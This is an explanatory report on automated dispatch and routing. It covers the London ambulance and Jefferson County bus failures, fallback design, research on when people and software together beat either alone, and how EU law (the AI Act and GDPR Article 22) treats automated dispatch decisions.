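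The auditors blamed AlphaRoute for inadequate and late routes, and the district for launching too many changes at once and excluding its own transport staff. Louisville Public Media's *JCPS, AlphaRoute push back against transportation auditor* (2024) reported that AlphaRoute's chief executive called several findings untrue. The company later sent the school board a 16-page response and denied that it had overlooked nearly all the pupils at two schools (Louisville Public Media, 2024). District managers accepted almost all of the recommendations but objected to how the lead auditor had presented them (Louisville Public Media, 2024).

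### Which faults came from automation?

Both failures had several causes, and some of them would have hurt a plan made by hand.

| Cause | London | Jefferson County |
|---|---|---|
| Automation | Staff lost the means to correct the computer | Staff couldn't check or revise the plan in time |
| Haste | Known faults and an untested standby computer | Final routes three weeks before term |
| Bad data | Wrong vehicle positions and statuses | Missing pupils, no rider counts, doubtful stop times |
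| Too few people | Too few call-takers | Too few drivers |

London is the clearer test because the computer worked the same way before and after 26 October. Its data had been poor for months without bringing the service down. Staff began working with it differently that day, so the move to near-full automation probably turned chronic faults into a collapse. But managers also changed the control room, the radio rules and the divisions that morning, so nobody can say how much each change contributed. Some managers blamed crews for deliberately misusing the system. The inquiry found only circumstantial evidence of this and thought it would have been one cause among many. Virginia Bottomley, the health secretary, told Parliament there had been failures "on all sides" (Hansard, 1993).

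The causes are harder to separate in Jefferson County. The district introduced new school choices, starting times and routes on the same day. It was short of drivers regardless of who planned the routes, and most drivers now had to complete at least three runs each morning instead of two.

But the shortage doesn't explain everything. Prismatic Services roughly calculated, ignoring distances, that about 500 buses might carry everyone if all elementary schools started at one time, all high schools an hour later and all middle schools an hour after that. Stronger evidence comes from the six additional starting times that AlphaRoute's plan used for 33 schools. These times could let a bus make an extra run, but by early 2024 only 26 buses had schedules that might benefit, and many others had less time between schools.

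Unfamiliarity with the routes was only part of the problem. In January 2024, after drivers had had months to learn the routes, the auditors watched morning arrivals at 12 schools, and at 10 of them at least one bus arrived after the bell. The district's buses also drove 45 percent more miles in December 2023 than in December 2022. The new school choices may account for some of the increase, but a plan that minimises the number of buses can easily add miles.

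Software contributed to this failure in a less obvious way, by removing a practical limit on how many routes could change at once. Nine coordinators working by hand could never have redrawn almost every route in the county in one summer. Software made that possible, but the people who had to check, drive and fix the new routes were no faster than before.

### What a working fallback needs

A fallback needs enough people to do the work by hand. Suppose a control room handles 60 jobs an hour. If each job takes a minute of a dispatcher's time with software and four minutes without, the room needs one dispatcher on a normal day and four during a failure. An operator that has cut its staff to one can dispatch only 15 jobs an hour by hand. It should either have trained people it can call in within minutes or decide in advance which jobs will wait.

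Those people also need practice. An operator could let dispatchers decide a random 5 percent of routine jobs themselves, without seeing the software's choice. If their choices take two minutes longer on average, this adds only 0.1 minutes to the average job. It isn't known how much practice is enough, so the operator should also hold drills, for example by switching the software off during a quiet hour and timing how long staff take to locate every vehicle and send the next one. Emergency services would need to keep the software running in the background so that they could return to it at once.

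A manual mode has to include a record of open jobs and vehicle positions that doesn't depend on the failed system. A printout every ten minutes would do for a small fleet. Staff also need a way to talk to crews directly, which London had restricted on the day its dispatch system failed. The backup has to work with the equipment in use, unlike London's standby computer. It should also cover partial failures, such as the Copenhagen server that silently left a quarter of emergency calls unprocessed.

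Someone on duty needs the authority to switch to the fallback and a rule for when to do it. The trigger could be a queue of exception messages that staff can't clear within ten minutes, or a radio check that finds more than one vehicle in 20 in the wrong place. London had months of fault reports and Jefferson County had its list of 70 schools, but neither warning stopped the launch.

Jefferson County had almost no fallback. It couldn't bring back the previous year's routes, because they no longer matched the starting times or the schools that pupils attended, so its only remaining option was to cancel classes. A district in that position could keep the old starting times for another year, or at least have a simpler plan ready that its drivers could run.

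Limiting how much a plan can change at once makes failures smaller and easier to repair. An operator can build the limit into the calculation:

$$\text{minimise } C(x)+\lambda\,d(x,x_0)$$

Here $C(x)$ is the cost of the new plan $x$, $d(x,x_0)$ is the number of customers whose service differs from the current plan $x_0$, and $\lambda$ is the penalty the operator assigns to each change. Suppose one plan saves 150 buses but changes the routes of 50,000 pupils, and another saves 90 and changes 15,000. If each change counts as 0.002 of a bus, the first plan scores 150 − 100 = 50 and the second scores 90 − 30 = 60, so the software picks the second. The operator can make more of the changes the following year, once the first ones work. Until then, the district has to run 60 more buses than under the first plan, and it may not have enough drivers for them. It would then have to cut some service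 openly instead of relying on a timetable that its drivers can't keep.

Introducing the software in stages also limits the damage, and it helps show which change caused a problem. The London inquiry recommended starting with call-taking and printed records, then giving human allocators reliable vehicle positions. The service should try automatic proposals only after that, at first as suggestions. Once everyone trusted the computer's choices, call-takers could send them on their own, but only for vehicles within a limit such as ten minutes. The inquiry expected this to take up to four years. Prismatic advised Jefferson County against another wholesale change for the following school year because, in its experience, a district needs at least a year to learn to use routing software well.

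Introducing dispatch software in stages helps only if the operator is willing to stop between them. The London Ambulance Service introduced its system in pieces during 1992, and the trials exposed most of the faults that contributed to its failure that October. But the service split up the rollout because it had missed deadlines, and managers moved on without waiting for each piece to work. An operator can avoid this by writing down, before each stage begins, the error rate and recovery time the system must reach before the next stage, and by keeping the previous arrangement ready to use until it does.

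## When do a person and software together beat either alone?

A person using software usually does better than the person alone, but worse than the better of the two working alone. The exceptions tend to be tasks where the person alone performs better than the software alone, or where each does a different part of the work. For dispatch, dividing the decisions between people and software therefore looks more promising than having a dispatcher review every decision.

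### The average combination

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured people alone, software alone and the two together. In more than 95 percent of the combinations, a person made the final decision after seeing the software's suggestion, so the results mostly concern decision support.

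The experiments scored performance in different ways, so the analysis converted each result to a common scale called Hedges' g:

$$g\approx\frac{\text{average score of one group}-\text{average score of the other}}{\text{standard deviation of individual scores}}$$

People and software together scored 0.64 standard deviations higher than people alone, but 0.23 lower than whichever of the two did better alone. On a task with a standard deviation of 10 points, the combination would score 6.4 points above the person and 2.3 points below the better performer.

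| Experiments | Combination compared with the better of the two alone |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| Person better than software | +0.46 |
| Software better than person | −0.54 |
| Choosing between set options | −0.27 |
| Creating something, such as a text or image | +0.19 (could be chance) |

Whether a person and software together beat either alone can depend on which is better at the task to begin with. In one study, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55 percent of the time alone, the software 73 percent and the two together 69 percent. For identifying birds in photographs, the figures were 81, 73 and 90 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust the software.

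People who start far behind the software have to close that gap before the combination can beat it, which may explain part of the pattern. Advice raised people's accuracy by 14 points on the hotel reviews and 9 points on the birds, but the combination beat both people and software alone only on the birds.

The comparison is also slightly biased against combinations. In a small experiment, chance has probably raised the higher of the two solo scores a little, which makes it harder for the combination to beat. This bias is unlikely to explain a shortfall as large as 0.54.

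If the law or the public requires a person to make dispatch decisions, a service can't use software alone, so the gain of 0.64 over people alone is the more relevant figure.

### What later research adds

The same team repeated the analysis for generative AI, such as chatbots. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find the studies, read them and extract the numbers. The agents add new studies as they appear, and by October 2026 the analysis covered 420 papers. People working with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone, by 0.35.

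The shortfall is calculated from only 54 experiments, because most studies never tested the AI alone. It shrinks to 0.20 without the eight most unusual experiments, so its size is uncertain, but its direction matches the earlier result, which came from an almost entirely different set of studies. Similarly, a company that only compares its dispatchers' performance before and after they get software can learn that the software helps them, but not whether it would have done better without them.

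Dividing the work between people and software looks more promising. Only three experiments in the 2024 analysis assigned each of them separate parts of a task in advance, and the small gain they showed could have been due to chance. In the 2026 analysis, combinations with some division of labour did better than the rest. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that this is only an association, since those experiments may also have differed in other ways.

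The earlier analysis found that explanations from the AI made no significant difference, while the later one found that people gained more from AI when it explained its output. Chatbots may give more useful explanations than older software did, but nobody has tested that directly here.

*Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), a reply to the 2024 analysis, calls for research on how people learn to work with AI. It also points out that using a statistical formula to combine independent human and AI judgements reliably beats either alone. The losses occur when people see the AI's answer and combine it with their own judgement themselves.

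### Counting the same evidence twice

Good advice can make even a careful dispatcher's decision worse if both rely on the same evidence, because the dispatcher may count that evidence twice. Suppose a trip usually takes 20 minutes, but a live traffic map suggests 40. If past experience and the map are equally reliable, the best estimate is 30. The software also predicts 40, but it took that figure from the same map, so the best estimate is still 30. A dispatcher who treats the prediction as separate confirmation would average 20, 40 and 40 and get about 33.

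Economists call this mistake correlation neglect. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, built a mathematical model of when it outweighs the benefit of advice. Their starting point is that the gain from advice has two parts:

$$L_H-L_{HA}=v(A\mid H)-\text{penalty}$$

Here $L_H$ is the person's average squared error without advice, and $L_{HA}$ is the same error with advice. The marginal value of the software's information, $v(A\mid H)$, is how much it would reduce the error of someone who knows what the person knows and uses the advice perfectly. The penalty is the average squared distance between that ideal user's decision and the person's actual decision. If the penalty is larger than the marginal value, advice increases the person's error.

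The value software adds to a person's judgment can differ greatly from its value alone. Amin and colleagues give the example of a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and a program each detect 70 percent of cases and wrongly flag 1 percent of healthy people. If one flags a patient and the other's opinion is unknown, the chance of disease is only 6.5 percent, perhaps too low to justify treatment. If both flag the patient, it is 83.1 percent. So each may be nearly useless alone but very valuable to the other, as long as they look at different evidence. In Copenhagen, the dispatcher and the cardiac arrest software listened to the same call, so there was probably less room for such a gain.

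The model measures shared evidence by the overlap, written $\lambda$:

$$\lambda=\frac{\text{facts that both the person and the software use}}{\text{all facts that the software uses}}$$

If the software uses ten equally informative facts and the dispatcher already knows six of them, the overlap is 0.6. The person's error with advice is then

$$L_{HA}=\frac{1}{T}\left(1+\frac{2\lambda\tau_A}{T}\right)$$

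Precision, written $\tau$, is higher for more reliable information. General experience of such cases has precision $\tau_0$, the person's information about this case has precision $\tau_H$, and the software's has precision $\tau_A$. $T$ is the sum of the three. If none of the evidence overlapped, the error would be $1/T$, and the bracket is the factor by which overlap multiplies that error. The person alone has an error of $1/(\tau_0+\tau_H)$, and the software alone has an error of $1/(\tau_0+\tau_A)$.

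In the traffic example, all three precisions are 1 and the overlap is complete. The dispatcher's error without advice is 1/2, or 0.50. With advice it rises to 1/3 × (1 + 2/3), or about 0.56, so advice that is as good as the dispatcher's own information makes the dispatcher less accurate. The next table keeps the precisions at 1 and changes the overlap. Each figure is a percentage of the person's error without advice.

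| Overlap | Marginal value of the advice | Penalty | Net reduction in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 23.1 | 0.9 | 22.2 |
| 60% | 11.1 | 4.4 | 6.7 |
| 85% | 3.9 | 8.3 | −4.4 |

When software relies more on facts that dispatchers already know, its advice adds less new information and the dispatchers double-count more of it. An operator comparing two products may therefore do better with the less accurate one if it uses facts that the dispatchers don't have.

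### Three patterns as software improves

The best arrangement changes as the software gets better, and how it changes depends on the overlap. Advice starts to help the person once the software's precision passes

$$\tau_{\text{aug}}=(\tau_0+\tau_H)(2\lambda-1)$$

This is zero or negative when the overlap is at most half, so advice then helps however weak the software is. The software alone beats the person with advice once its precision passes

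$$\tau_{\text{auto}}=m+\sqrt{m^2+\frac{\tau_H(\tau_0+\tau_H)}{2\lambda}},\qquad m=\frac{\tau_H-2\lambda\tau_0}{4\lambda}$$

The combination can beat both only if the overlap is below

$$\bar\lambda=\frac12+\frac{\tau_H}{2(\tau_0+\tau_H)}$$

When $\tau_0$ and $\tau_H$ both equal 1, this limit is 0.75. The table shows which arrangement has the smallest error at each level of software precision.

| Overlap | Person alone is best | Person with advice is best | Software alone is best |
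|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | Never | Up to 2.56 | Above 2.56 |
| 60% | Below 0.40 | From 0.40 to 1.21 | Above 1.21 |
| 85% | Below 1 | Never | Above 1 |

With little overlap, dispatchers should use the software's advice from the start, and the software should take over only when it is far more precise than they are. With moderate overlap, the operator should keep the software from dispatchers while it is weak, let it advise them as it improves, and let it decide alone once it has improved further. With high overlap, the operator should let dispatchers decide without the software until it is better than they are, then let it decide alone.

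In all three patterns, the software alone eventually performs best. Amin and colleagues call automation inevitable if software keeps improving and people don't get better at using it. In this model, a person who used the advice perfectly would always improve the result, so the only reason to remove people is that they misuse the advice.

### Does automation have to win?

Software alone beats a person with advice only if it can learn enough. In the model, software improves by using more of the facts it can access, but it can't access all of them. If the overlap is 10 percent and the other precisions are still 1, the software needs a precision of 5.74 to beat the person with advice. If all the facts it can access add up to a precision of only 4, it can't reach 5.74, and the combination remains best. A dispatch system with no way to record that a gate is locked is limited in this way.

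Operators can raise the ceiling by giving the software new data, such as drivers' reports of closed roads. This also changes the overlap, which is fixed in the model for a given kind of work. That assumption is reasonable if each new version of the software draws at random on the same pool of facts, but a designer can lower the overlap by adding facts that dispatchers lack. Amin and colleagues recommend training software to predict what people miss.

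The assumption that people don't learn is weaker. A dispatcher who sees "40 minutes, from the live traffic map" next to the software's prediction can tell that the prediction uses evidence they already have. Training might also help. Even a partial reduction in double-counting raises the precision at which automation becomes the better choice.

The model assumes that people know exactly how reliable they and the software are, and that their only mistake is treating the two as independent. People may also give the advice too little weight, which would reduce the double-counting but make less use of the new information. The model also leaves out the cost of people's time. If an operator counts wages, automation can become worthwhile before the software alone is more accurate than the person and software together.

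The model uses the same arrangement for every case, which may be its most important limitation for a dispatch service. An operator can instead let the software decide the cases it handles well and give the rest to people.

### Finding the cases to automate

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, a paper they revised in August 2026, offer a way to choose those cases without first working out how people think. It applies to yes-or-no questions and has four steps:

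1. Adjust the software's scores so that they mean what they say. Of all the cases it scores at 70 percent, the answer should be yes in 70 percent.
2. Show people the score for each case and let them decide.
3. Measure how often they are right at each score. This gives a curve, $V(x)$, where $x$ is the score.
4. Automate the cases where the software alone would be right more often.

Software that scores a case at $x$ and picks the likelier answer is right with probability $x$ or $1-x$, whichever is larger. The rule is therefore to automate when

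$$\max(x,1-x)>V(x)$$

The curve reflects everything that affects people's accuracy, including their private knowledge, biases and effort. It can also predict the results of untried arrangements, assuming that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see.

To test the method, Agarwal and colleagues paid 1,501 Americans to judge whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. Each person judged 30 statements and could search the web. They also saw a score from GPT-4o, a leading OpenAI model when the experiment began in July 2024. The model had no web access.

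| Score shown (chance that the statement is true) | People right | Software right |
|---|---|---|
| 24% | 73% | 76% |
| 50% | 62% | 50% |
| 57% | 64% | 57% |
| 81% | 79% | 81% |

People who saw the software's score were more accurate than the software alone when it was unsure, and less accurate when it was confident. The two were equally accurate at scores of 33 and 69 percent, so the best policy was to give people the statements in between and automate the rest. Overall, people with the score were right 73.5 percent of the time and the software alone 73.3 percent, so an operator that looked only at these averages would have missed the difference.

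### What advice added

In September 2024, a second experiment tested five policies on 2,000 new participants, each of whom judged eight statements under each policy. The table also includes a calculated result for full automation. The times are averages over all statements, counting those the software decided as zero.

| Who decides | Right answers | Human time per statement |
|---|---|---|
| People, without a score | 68.9% | 48 seconds |
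| People, with the exact score | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
| People, with one of three rough scores | 72.5% | 45 seconds |
| Software | 73.3% | None |
| Software when confident, otherwise people without a score | 74.7% | 16 seconds |
| Software when confident, otherwise people with the score | 74.9% | 20 seconds |

Selective automation beat every other policy. Showing people the score for the uncertain statements added only 0.2 points, which could easily be chance. This makes sense, because a score near 50 percent gives people almost no information. In the Swedish ambulance estimate, splitting by confidence also captured nearly all of the possible gain.

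People also trust their own research too much. Of the statements that participants in the first experiment called certainly false, 29 percent were true. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting this overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting people's neglect of the score would have added only 0.1. Professional radiologists in an earlier study distrusted the AI rather than overrating themselves, so it isn't clear which bias to expect in dispatchers.

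All five of the method's predictions were within 1.6 points of the actual result. People without a score did better than predicted, probably because statements that were easy for the software were also easy for them.

Better software reduces what people can add. The researchers scored 5,000 of the statements again with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, and used the curve from 2024 to predict the results. With web access, the model alone was right 86.4 percent of the time. The best policy would still give people 13.9 percent of the statements but raise accuracy only to 86.7 percent, so people would have to check about 139 statements to gain three more right answers. Showing people the score and letting them decide every statement would lower accuracy to 83.0 percent.

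Even this may understate the software's accuracy, because 12 of the 20 apparent mistakes the researchers checked came from wrong or unclear answers in the test itself. But the prediction assumes that people would respond to a score from the new model exactly as they did to one from the old.

### Evidence instead of a verdict

A similar experiment at Google DeepMind found that AI help can matter in uncertain cases if it gives people something to check. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), people and an AI system judged the accuracy of 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models. The system answered 50 times for each sentence, and its confidence was the share of those answers that agreed.

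The AI alone was right 87.7 percent of the time. People were right 75.1 percent of the time individually and 80.6 percent by majority vote. In the 280 cases where the AI's confidence was 62 percent or less, the AI was right 60.5 percent of the time and the people's vote 71.3 percent. Giving those cases to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3 percent. The researchers chose the 62 percent cutoff because it was among the best for these same sentences, so the gain would probably be slightly smaller on a new set.

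They then tried nine kinds of help on the uncertain cases. Only one clearly improved people's accuracy, from 69.3 to 73.3 percent for individuals. It showed people the AI's search results and the quotations the AI had picked out, but not its reasoning or verdict. When people also saw the reasoning and verdict, they did better where the AI was right and worse where it was wrong.

With this kind of help and a majority vote, overall accuracy rose from 89.3 to 91.3 percent, though some of the gain came from the raters' added practice. In a later round, practised raters without help brought the split to 90.3 percent accuracy, and the evidence no longer made a clear difference. Showing raters the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate.

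These results are more consistent with the fact-checking experiment than they first appear. A score of 52 percent is of little use by itself, but a person can see where to look when given two quotations that contradict each other. Similarly, when a dispatch decision is uncertain, the software could show two conflicting reports about a road instead of the van it recommends. The results also support the call for research on learning, because help that works for new dispatchers may be useless or harmful a few months later.

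### Learning to defer

A rule that sends calls to a dispatcher when the software's confidence is low doesn't account for how well the dispatcher would do. Suppose that on calls with a poor line, the software is right 60 percent of the time and dispatchers are right 50 percent of the time. The rule sends those calls to dispatchers and makes the results worse. A method called learning to defer trains the system on both its own past errors and people's, so it can learn to pass on only the cases where the person is likely to do better.

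Most of these methods treat people's accuracy as fixed, but it can change with the cases they receive. Under one possible policy in the fact-checking study, the software would approve statements that were probably true and people would judge the rest. If people were as accurate on those remaining statements as they were when they judged every statement, they would be right 61.2 percent of the time. The curve predicts 65.3 percent, because people would know that the obviously true statements had been removed and would be more willing to answer "false". Similarly, a dispatcher who knows that only doubtful cases arrive may check each one more carefully.

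The person can also decide when to hand a decision to the software. *Designing Algorithmic Delegates* (Greenwood, Levy and colleagues, 2025) studies software that a person either trusts with a decision entirely or doesn't use. The person chooses based only on what they can see, so they make the same choice in all cases that look the same to them. The software that works best with a person in this way may not be the software that performs best alone.

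A person and software together can beat either alone when each handles the jobs it does better. In a hypothetical depot, half the jobs are hospital deliveries and half are ordinary parcels. The dispatcher gets 90 percent of hospital jobs and 85 percent of parcels right, an average of 87.5. One program gets 80 and 90 percent right, an average of 85. Another gets 60 and 95 percent, an average of 77.5. The dispatcher keeps the hospital jobs with either program and hands over the parcels, so the team scores 90 percent with the first program and 92.5 with the second, even though the second is less accurate overall. Greenwood and colleagues show that finding the best program for such a team is computationally hard in general, though gradually adjusting a program to the cases people hand over often works quite well.

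### Three confidence groups at a dispatch centre

Suppose a dispatch centre makes 1,000 decisions a day, and its software sorts them by how confident it is. A trial gives these invented results:

| Software's confidence | Decisions | Software right | Dispatcher right alone | Dispatcher right with advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 700 | 97% | 90% | 95% |
| Medium | 200 | 85% | 82% | 86% |
| Low | 100 | 55% | 75% | 72% |

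The dispatcher's advantage in the low group might come from private information, such as the knowledge that helped the car-parts buyers with new products. Advice makes the dispatcher slightly worse there because it is wrong almost half the time. If each human decision takes 30 seconds, the policies compare as follows:

| Policy | Right decisions | Dispatcher's time |
|---|---|---|
| Dispatcher decides everything alone | 869 | 8 h 20 min |
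| Software decides everything | 904 | None |
| Dispatcher decides everything with advice | 909 | 8 h 20 min |
| Software decides high and medium, dispatcher decides low alone | 924 | 50 min |
| Software decides high, dispatcher decides medium with advice and low alone | 926 | 2 h 30 min |

Advising the dispatcher on every decision beats both the dispatcher alone and the software alone here, so it counts as complementarity. But selective automation gets 15 more decisions right than advising on everything, in a tenth of the time. Giving the dispatcher the medium group as well gets two more decisions right but takes another 100 minutes. Most operators would probably spend that time on the low group instead, where 25 decisions are still wrong.

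The policy depends on how well the software's confidence matches its accuracy. If the city changes its road layout and accuracy in the high-confidence group falls to 88 percent while the software stays just as confident, the software and dispatcher together get 861 decisions right, fewer than the dispatcher alone. Nobody would otherwise review those 700 decisions, so the operator would have to keep checking a random sample of them.

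### When decisions depend on each other

Fact-checking is simpler than dispatch because judging one statement doesn't change the answer to the next, whereas sending a van to one job makes it unavailable for the others. In the original three-van example, suppose the software is confident only that van A is nearest to job 1, so it sends van A there and leaves jobs 2 and 3 to the dispatcher. The best total the dispatcher can then achieve is 26 minutes, compared with 19 for a plan that covers all three jobs.

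Selective automation therefore has to work on whole plans rather than single jobs. One approach is to send only the vans whose jobs don't depend on the missing information. Suppose the gate on van B's road might be locked. The software can compare the best plan if the gate is locked with the best plan if it is open. If van A goes to job 2 in both plans and the other two vans swap jobs, van A can leave at once, and the dispatcher only has to find out about the gate before sending the others.

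Doubtful cases also tend to arrive together. If each takes a dispatcher 30 seconds, 100 of them spread over a day take 50 minutes in total. But if snow produces 60 doubtful cases within 20 minutes, one dispatcher can handle only 40 in that time, and the other 20 have to wait. It may then be better to let the software decide some cases it would normally pass to the dispatcher, because waiting ten minutes for a good decision can do more harm than acting on a mediocre one immediately.

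Errors also differ in cost, while both fact-checking experiments counted every wrong answer equally. With unequal costs, an operator should let the software decide a group of cases alone if

$$e_s h_s<e_p h_p+t$$

Here $e_s$ and $e_p$ are the error rates of the software and the person, $h_s$ and $h_p$ are the average harm from one of their errors, and $t$ is the cost of the person's time for one decision, in the same units as the harm. In the high-confidence group above, the software is wrong 3 percent of the time and the dispatcher with advice is wrong 5 percent of the time. Ignoring the cost of time, the dispatcher should still make the decision when the software's errors do, on average, more than 1.7 times as much harm as the dispatcher's.

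The curve is also harder to draw for dispatchers than for fact-checkers. A statement is true or false whoever judges it, but a dispatch centre can observe the outcome only for the vehicle it sent. It can use location records to estimate how long another van would have taken, but whether a different ambulance would have saved a patient is much harder to establish. The method therefore suits decisions about travel time better than decisions about medical priority.

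## What does the law require of automated dispatch?

No general rule in the European Union or the United States requires a person to approve every dispatch decision. European law regulates particular uses, such as handling emergency calls, making decisions with serious effects on an individual, and managing couriers and ride-hailing drivers. An operator can therefore often automate only some decisions if it finds that works best, but it may have to explain decisions, let people contest them, and have someone available to stop the software.

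As of early December 2026, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the only one of the three main European laws that fully applies across the EU. The AI Act's duties for emergency dispatch start in December 2027, and most member states have missed the deadline to adopt the rules on platform work.

### Emergency dispatch under the AI Act

The AI Act puts its heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. The list in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III* includes AI systems that "evaluate and classify emergency calls", dispatch police, firefighters or medical aid, or set priorities for dispatching them. It also includes AI that allocates tasks to workers based on their behaviour or personal traits.

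A system can be on the list even if a person makes the final decision. The first five examples in the table come from the European Commission's *Essential Services* page and the last three from its *Employment* page.

| What the AI system does | High-risk? |
|---|---|
| Sets the urgency of emergency calls and routes responders | Yes |
| Listens to a call and alerts the call-taker to signs of a life-threatening emergency | Yes |
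| Flags urgent calls in the queue, while a person decides which to answer first | Yes |
| Transcribes a call and identifies keywords, without classifying the call | No |
| Forecasts disasters, with no link to dispatch | No |
| Assigns shifts using workers' punctuality and record of declined offers | Yes |
| Adjusts ride-hailing drivers' pay using their ratings and completion times | Yes |
| Tells couriers where demand will be high, with no penalty for ignoring it | No |

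The Copenhagen software that listened for cardiac arrests matches the second example almost exactly. The Swedish risk score would also count, because it prioritized waiting patients. An assistant and a transcription tool can be hard to tell apart, since both may pick out keywords. A transcription tool that began marking "not breathing" as urgent would probably count as an assistant. These examples are the Commission's interpretation of the law, and the courts make the final decision.

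Most delivery software probably isn't on the high-risk list. A program that assigns vans by travel time alone doesn't use anyone's behaviour or traits, but it might become high-risk if it started favouring drivers who rarely decline jobs.

The Act also covers only AI systems, roughly software that infers from its input how to produce predictions, recommendations or decisions. A fixed list of ambulance stations for each zone is unlikely to qualify. It is less clear whether a routing optimiser does, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, includes "AI systems based on search and optimisation" among its technical categories, so an operator can't assume that its optimiser is exempt.

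### What Article 14 requires

Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the supplier of a high-risk system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it runs. Those people must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse that output
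- stop the system safely

The European Commission's *Article 26* gives the organisation that uses the system its own duties. The organisation must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. It must suspend the system if it has reason to think normal use presents a serious risk, and keep the automatic logs for at least six months. Employers must tell workers before using such a system on them. The organisation must also tell people when a listed system makes or helps make decisions about them, which would seem to include emergency callers.

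None of this requires a person to approve each ambulance dispatch. Article 14 requires that kind of approval only for remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. Two qualified people must separately confirm each match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

An emergency service could therefore let software send ambulances immediately while a supervisor watches and can redirect them. It is less clear whether one supervisor is enough for 60 ambulances, because oversight has to match the system's risks, its autonomy and how the service uses it.

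It is also unclear how anyone would check that the oversight works. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that there is no settled standard for when oversight is effective or when overseers understand a system well enough. Awareness of automation bias is a weak safeguard by itself, since training people about it has reduced some errors but not others. A service could give its dispatchers an hour's training and a stop button without knowing how many wrong recommendations they would catch, and an inspector would find it easier to check for the button than to measure how many they catch.

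### Three dates for the same software

These duties were to begin in August 2026. The July amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in the table, mainly because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

Software that is already on the market or in use by then has to comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. So if a public ambulance service starts using a new triage system in November 2027 and doesn't change its design, it has until August 2030 to comply. If the system first becomes available in January 2028, it has to comply from the start. A private operator with the older system might never have to comply.

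This rewards operators for buying early and changing little, an odd incentive for software that needs updates to stay accurate. The Swedish team updated its model twice in almost four years. It isn't clear whether retraining on newer data would count as a significant change in design.

### Decisions that software makes alone

Article 22 of the GDPR, which already applies, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person get a human to intervene, give their view and contest the decision.

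For most deliveries this makes no difference, because a parcel that arrives two hours later doesn't significantly affect the customer, but a decision about an ambulance can significantly affect a patient. Article 22 is also stricter about health data, which an organisation can use for such decisions only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest. A caller with chest pain can't give considered consent, so a service that wants software to set medical priorities on its own would probably need a specific law that allows it.

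Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) argues that people lose the GDPR's protection when a human takes part in the decision, and that they may then learn little about how the organisation made it. This goes slightly too far, because people can still ask for their own data. But the right to meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision depends largely on Article 22, so an organisation has a reason to make a person click "accept" on the software's decisions.

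### When does a score become a decision?

The EU Court of Justice narrowed this gap in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave her a poor score. She asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score, and the agency gave only a general outline. It argued that it merely supplied information and that the bank made the decision.

The court disagreed and ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make a contract. According to the German court that had referred the case, a low enough score almost always led the bank to refuse a loan. The Court of Justice also worried that counting only the bank's refusal as a decision would create a loophole. The agency wouldn't have to explain its score, and the bank couldn't explain it because it didn't know how the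 agency had worked it out.

The ruling matters for dispatch advice that people nearly always follow. Suppose an outside company scores emergency calls, and a control room almost never sends an ambulance to a call with a low score. The company could then count as making the decision under Article 22, even though a dispatcher formally makes it.

It is less certain that the ruling covers software that a service runs for its own dispatchers. The service then has no second organisation to shift responsibility to, so part of the court's reasoning doesn't apply. The older test, from guidelines that EU data protection authorities adopted in 2018, would still matter. Under that test, an organisation can't avoid Article 22 by adding a token human reviewer. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data.

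The court didn't set a compliance rate at which advice becomes a decision, and a fixed rate would be a poor test. Two control rooms might each accept 392 of 400 recommendations, or 98 percent. In the first, dispatchers look at the map, spend about 40 seconds on each recommendation and reject eight for reasons they record. In the second, they spend at most two seconds on each and reject eight by misclicking. There is a good argument that people make the decisions in the first room, but almost none that they do in the second.

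Records of what reviewers looked at, how long they took and why they disagreed with the software would be better evidence of their independence than a higher override rate. Encouraging them to override more often to prove their independence would be a mistake if the extra overrides were worse than the software's choices, as many seem to have been in the Swedish trial.

### The Uber and Ola rulings

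In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied Article 22 to dispatch itself. Drivers had sued Uber and Ola, an Indian ride-hailing company, mostly to find out how the companies' software made decisions about them. Between them, the rulings treated five kinds of decision as automated:

- allocating rides
- setting fares
- rating drivers
- calculating the probability that a driver had committed fraud
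- deactivating drivers' accounts over suspected fraud

A lower court had found that Uber's matching didn't affect drivers significantly enough. The appeal court disagreed because the allocation of rides affects what drivers earn. One match may be worth only a few euros, but the same software makes every match, so the effect on earnings can add up.

Uber argued that employees reviewed its fraud cases before it deactivated anyone. The appeal court found that this review was little more than symbolic. Uber hadn't shown what qualifications and knowledge its reviewers had or what they did in these cases, and the drivers had no real chance to give their side. An operator that relies on human review therefore needs evidence of it, since a court may not accept a description of how the process is supposed to work.

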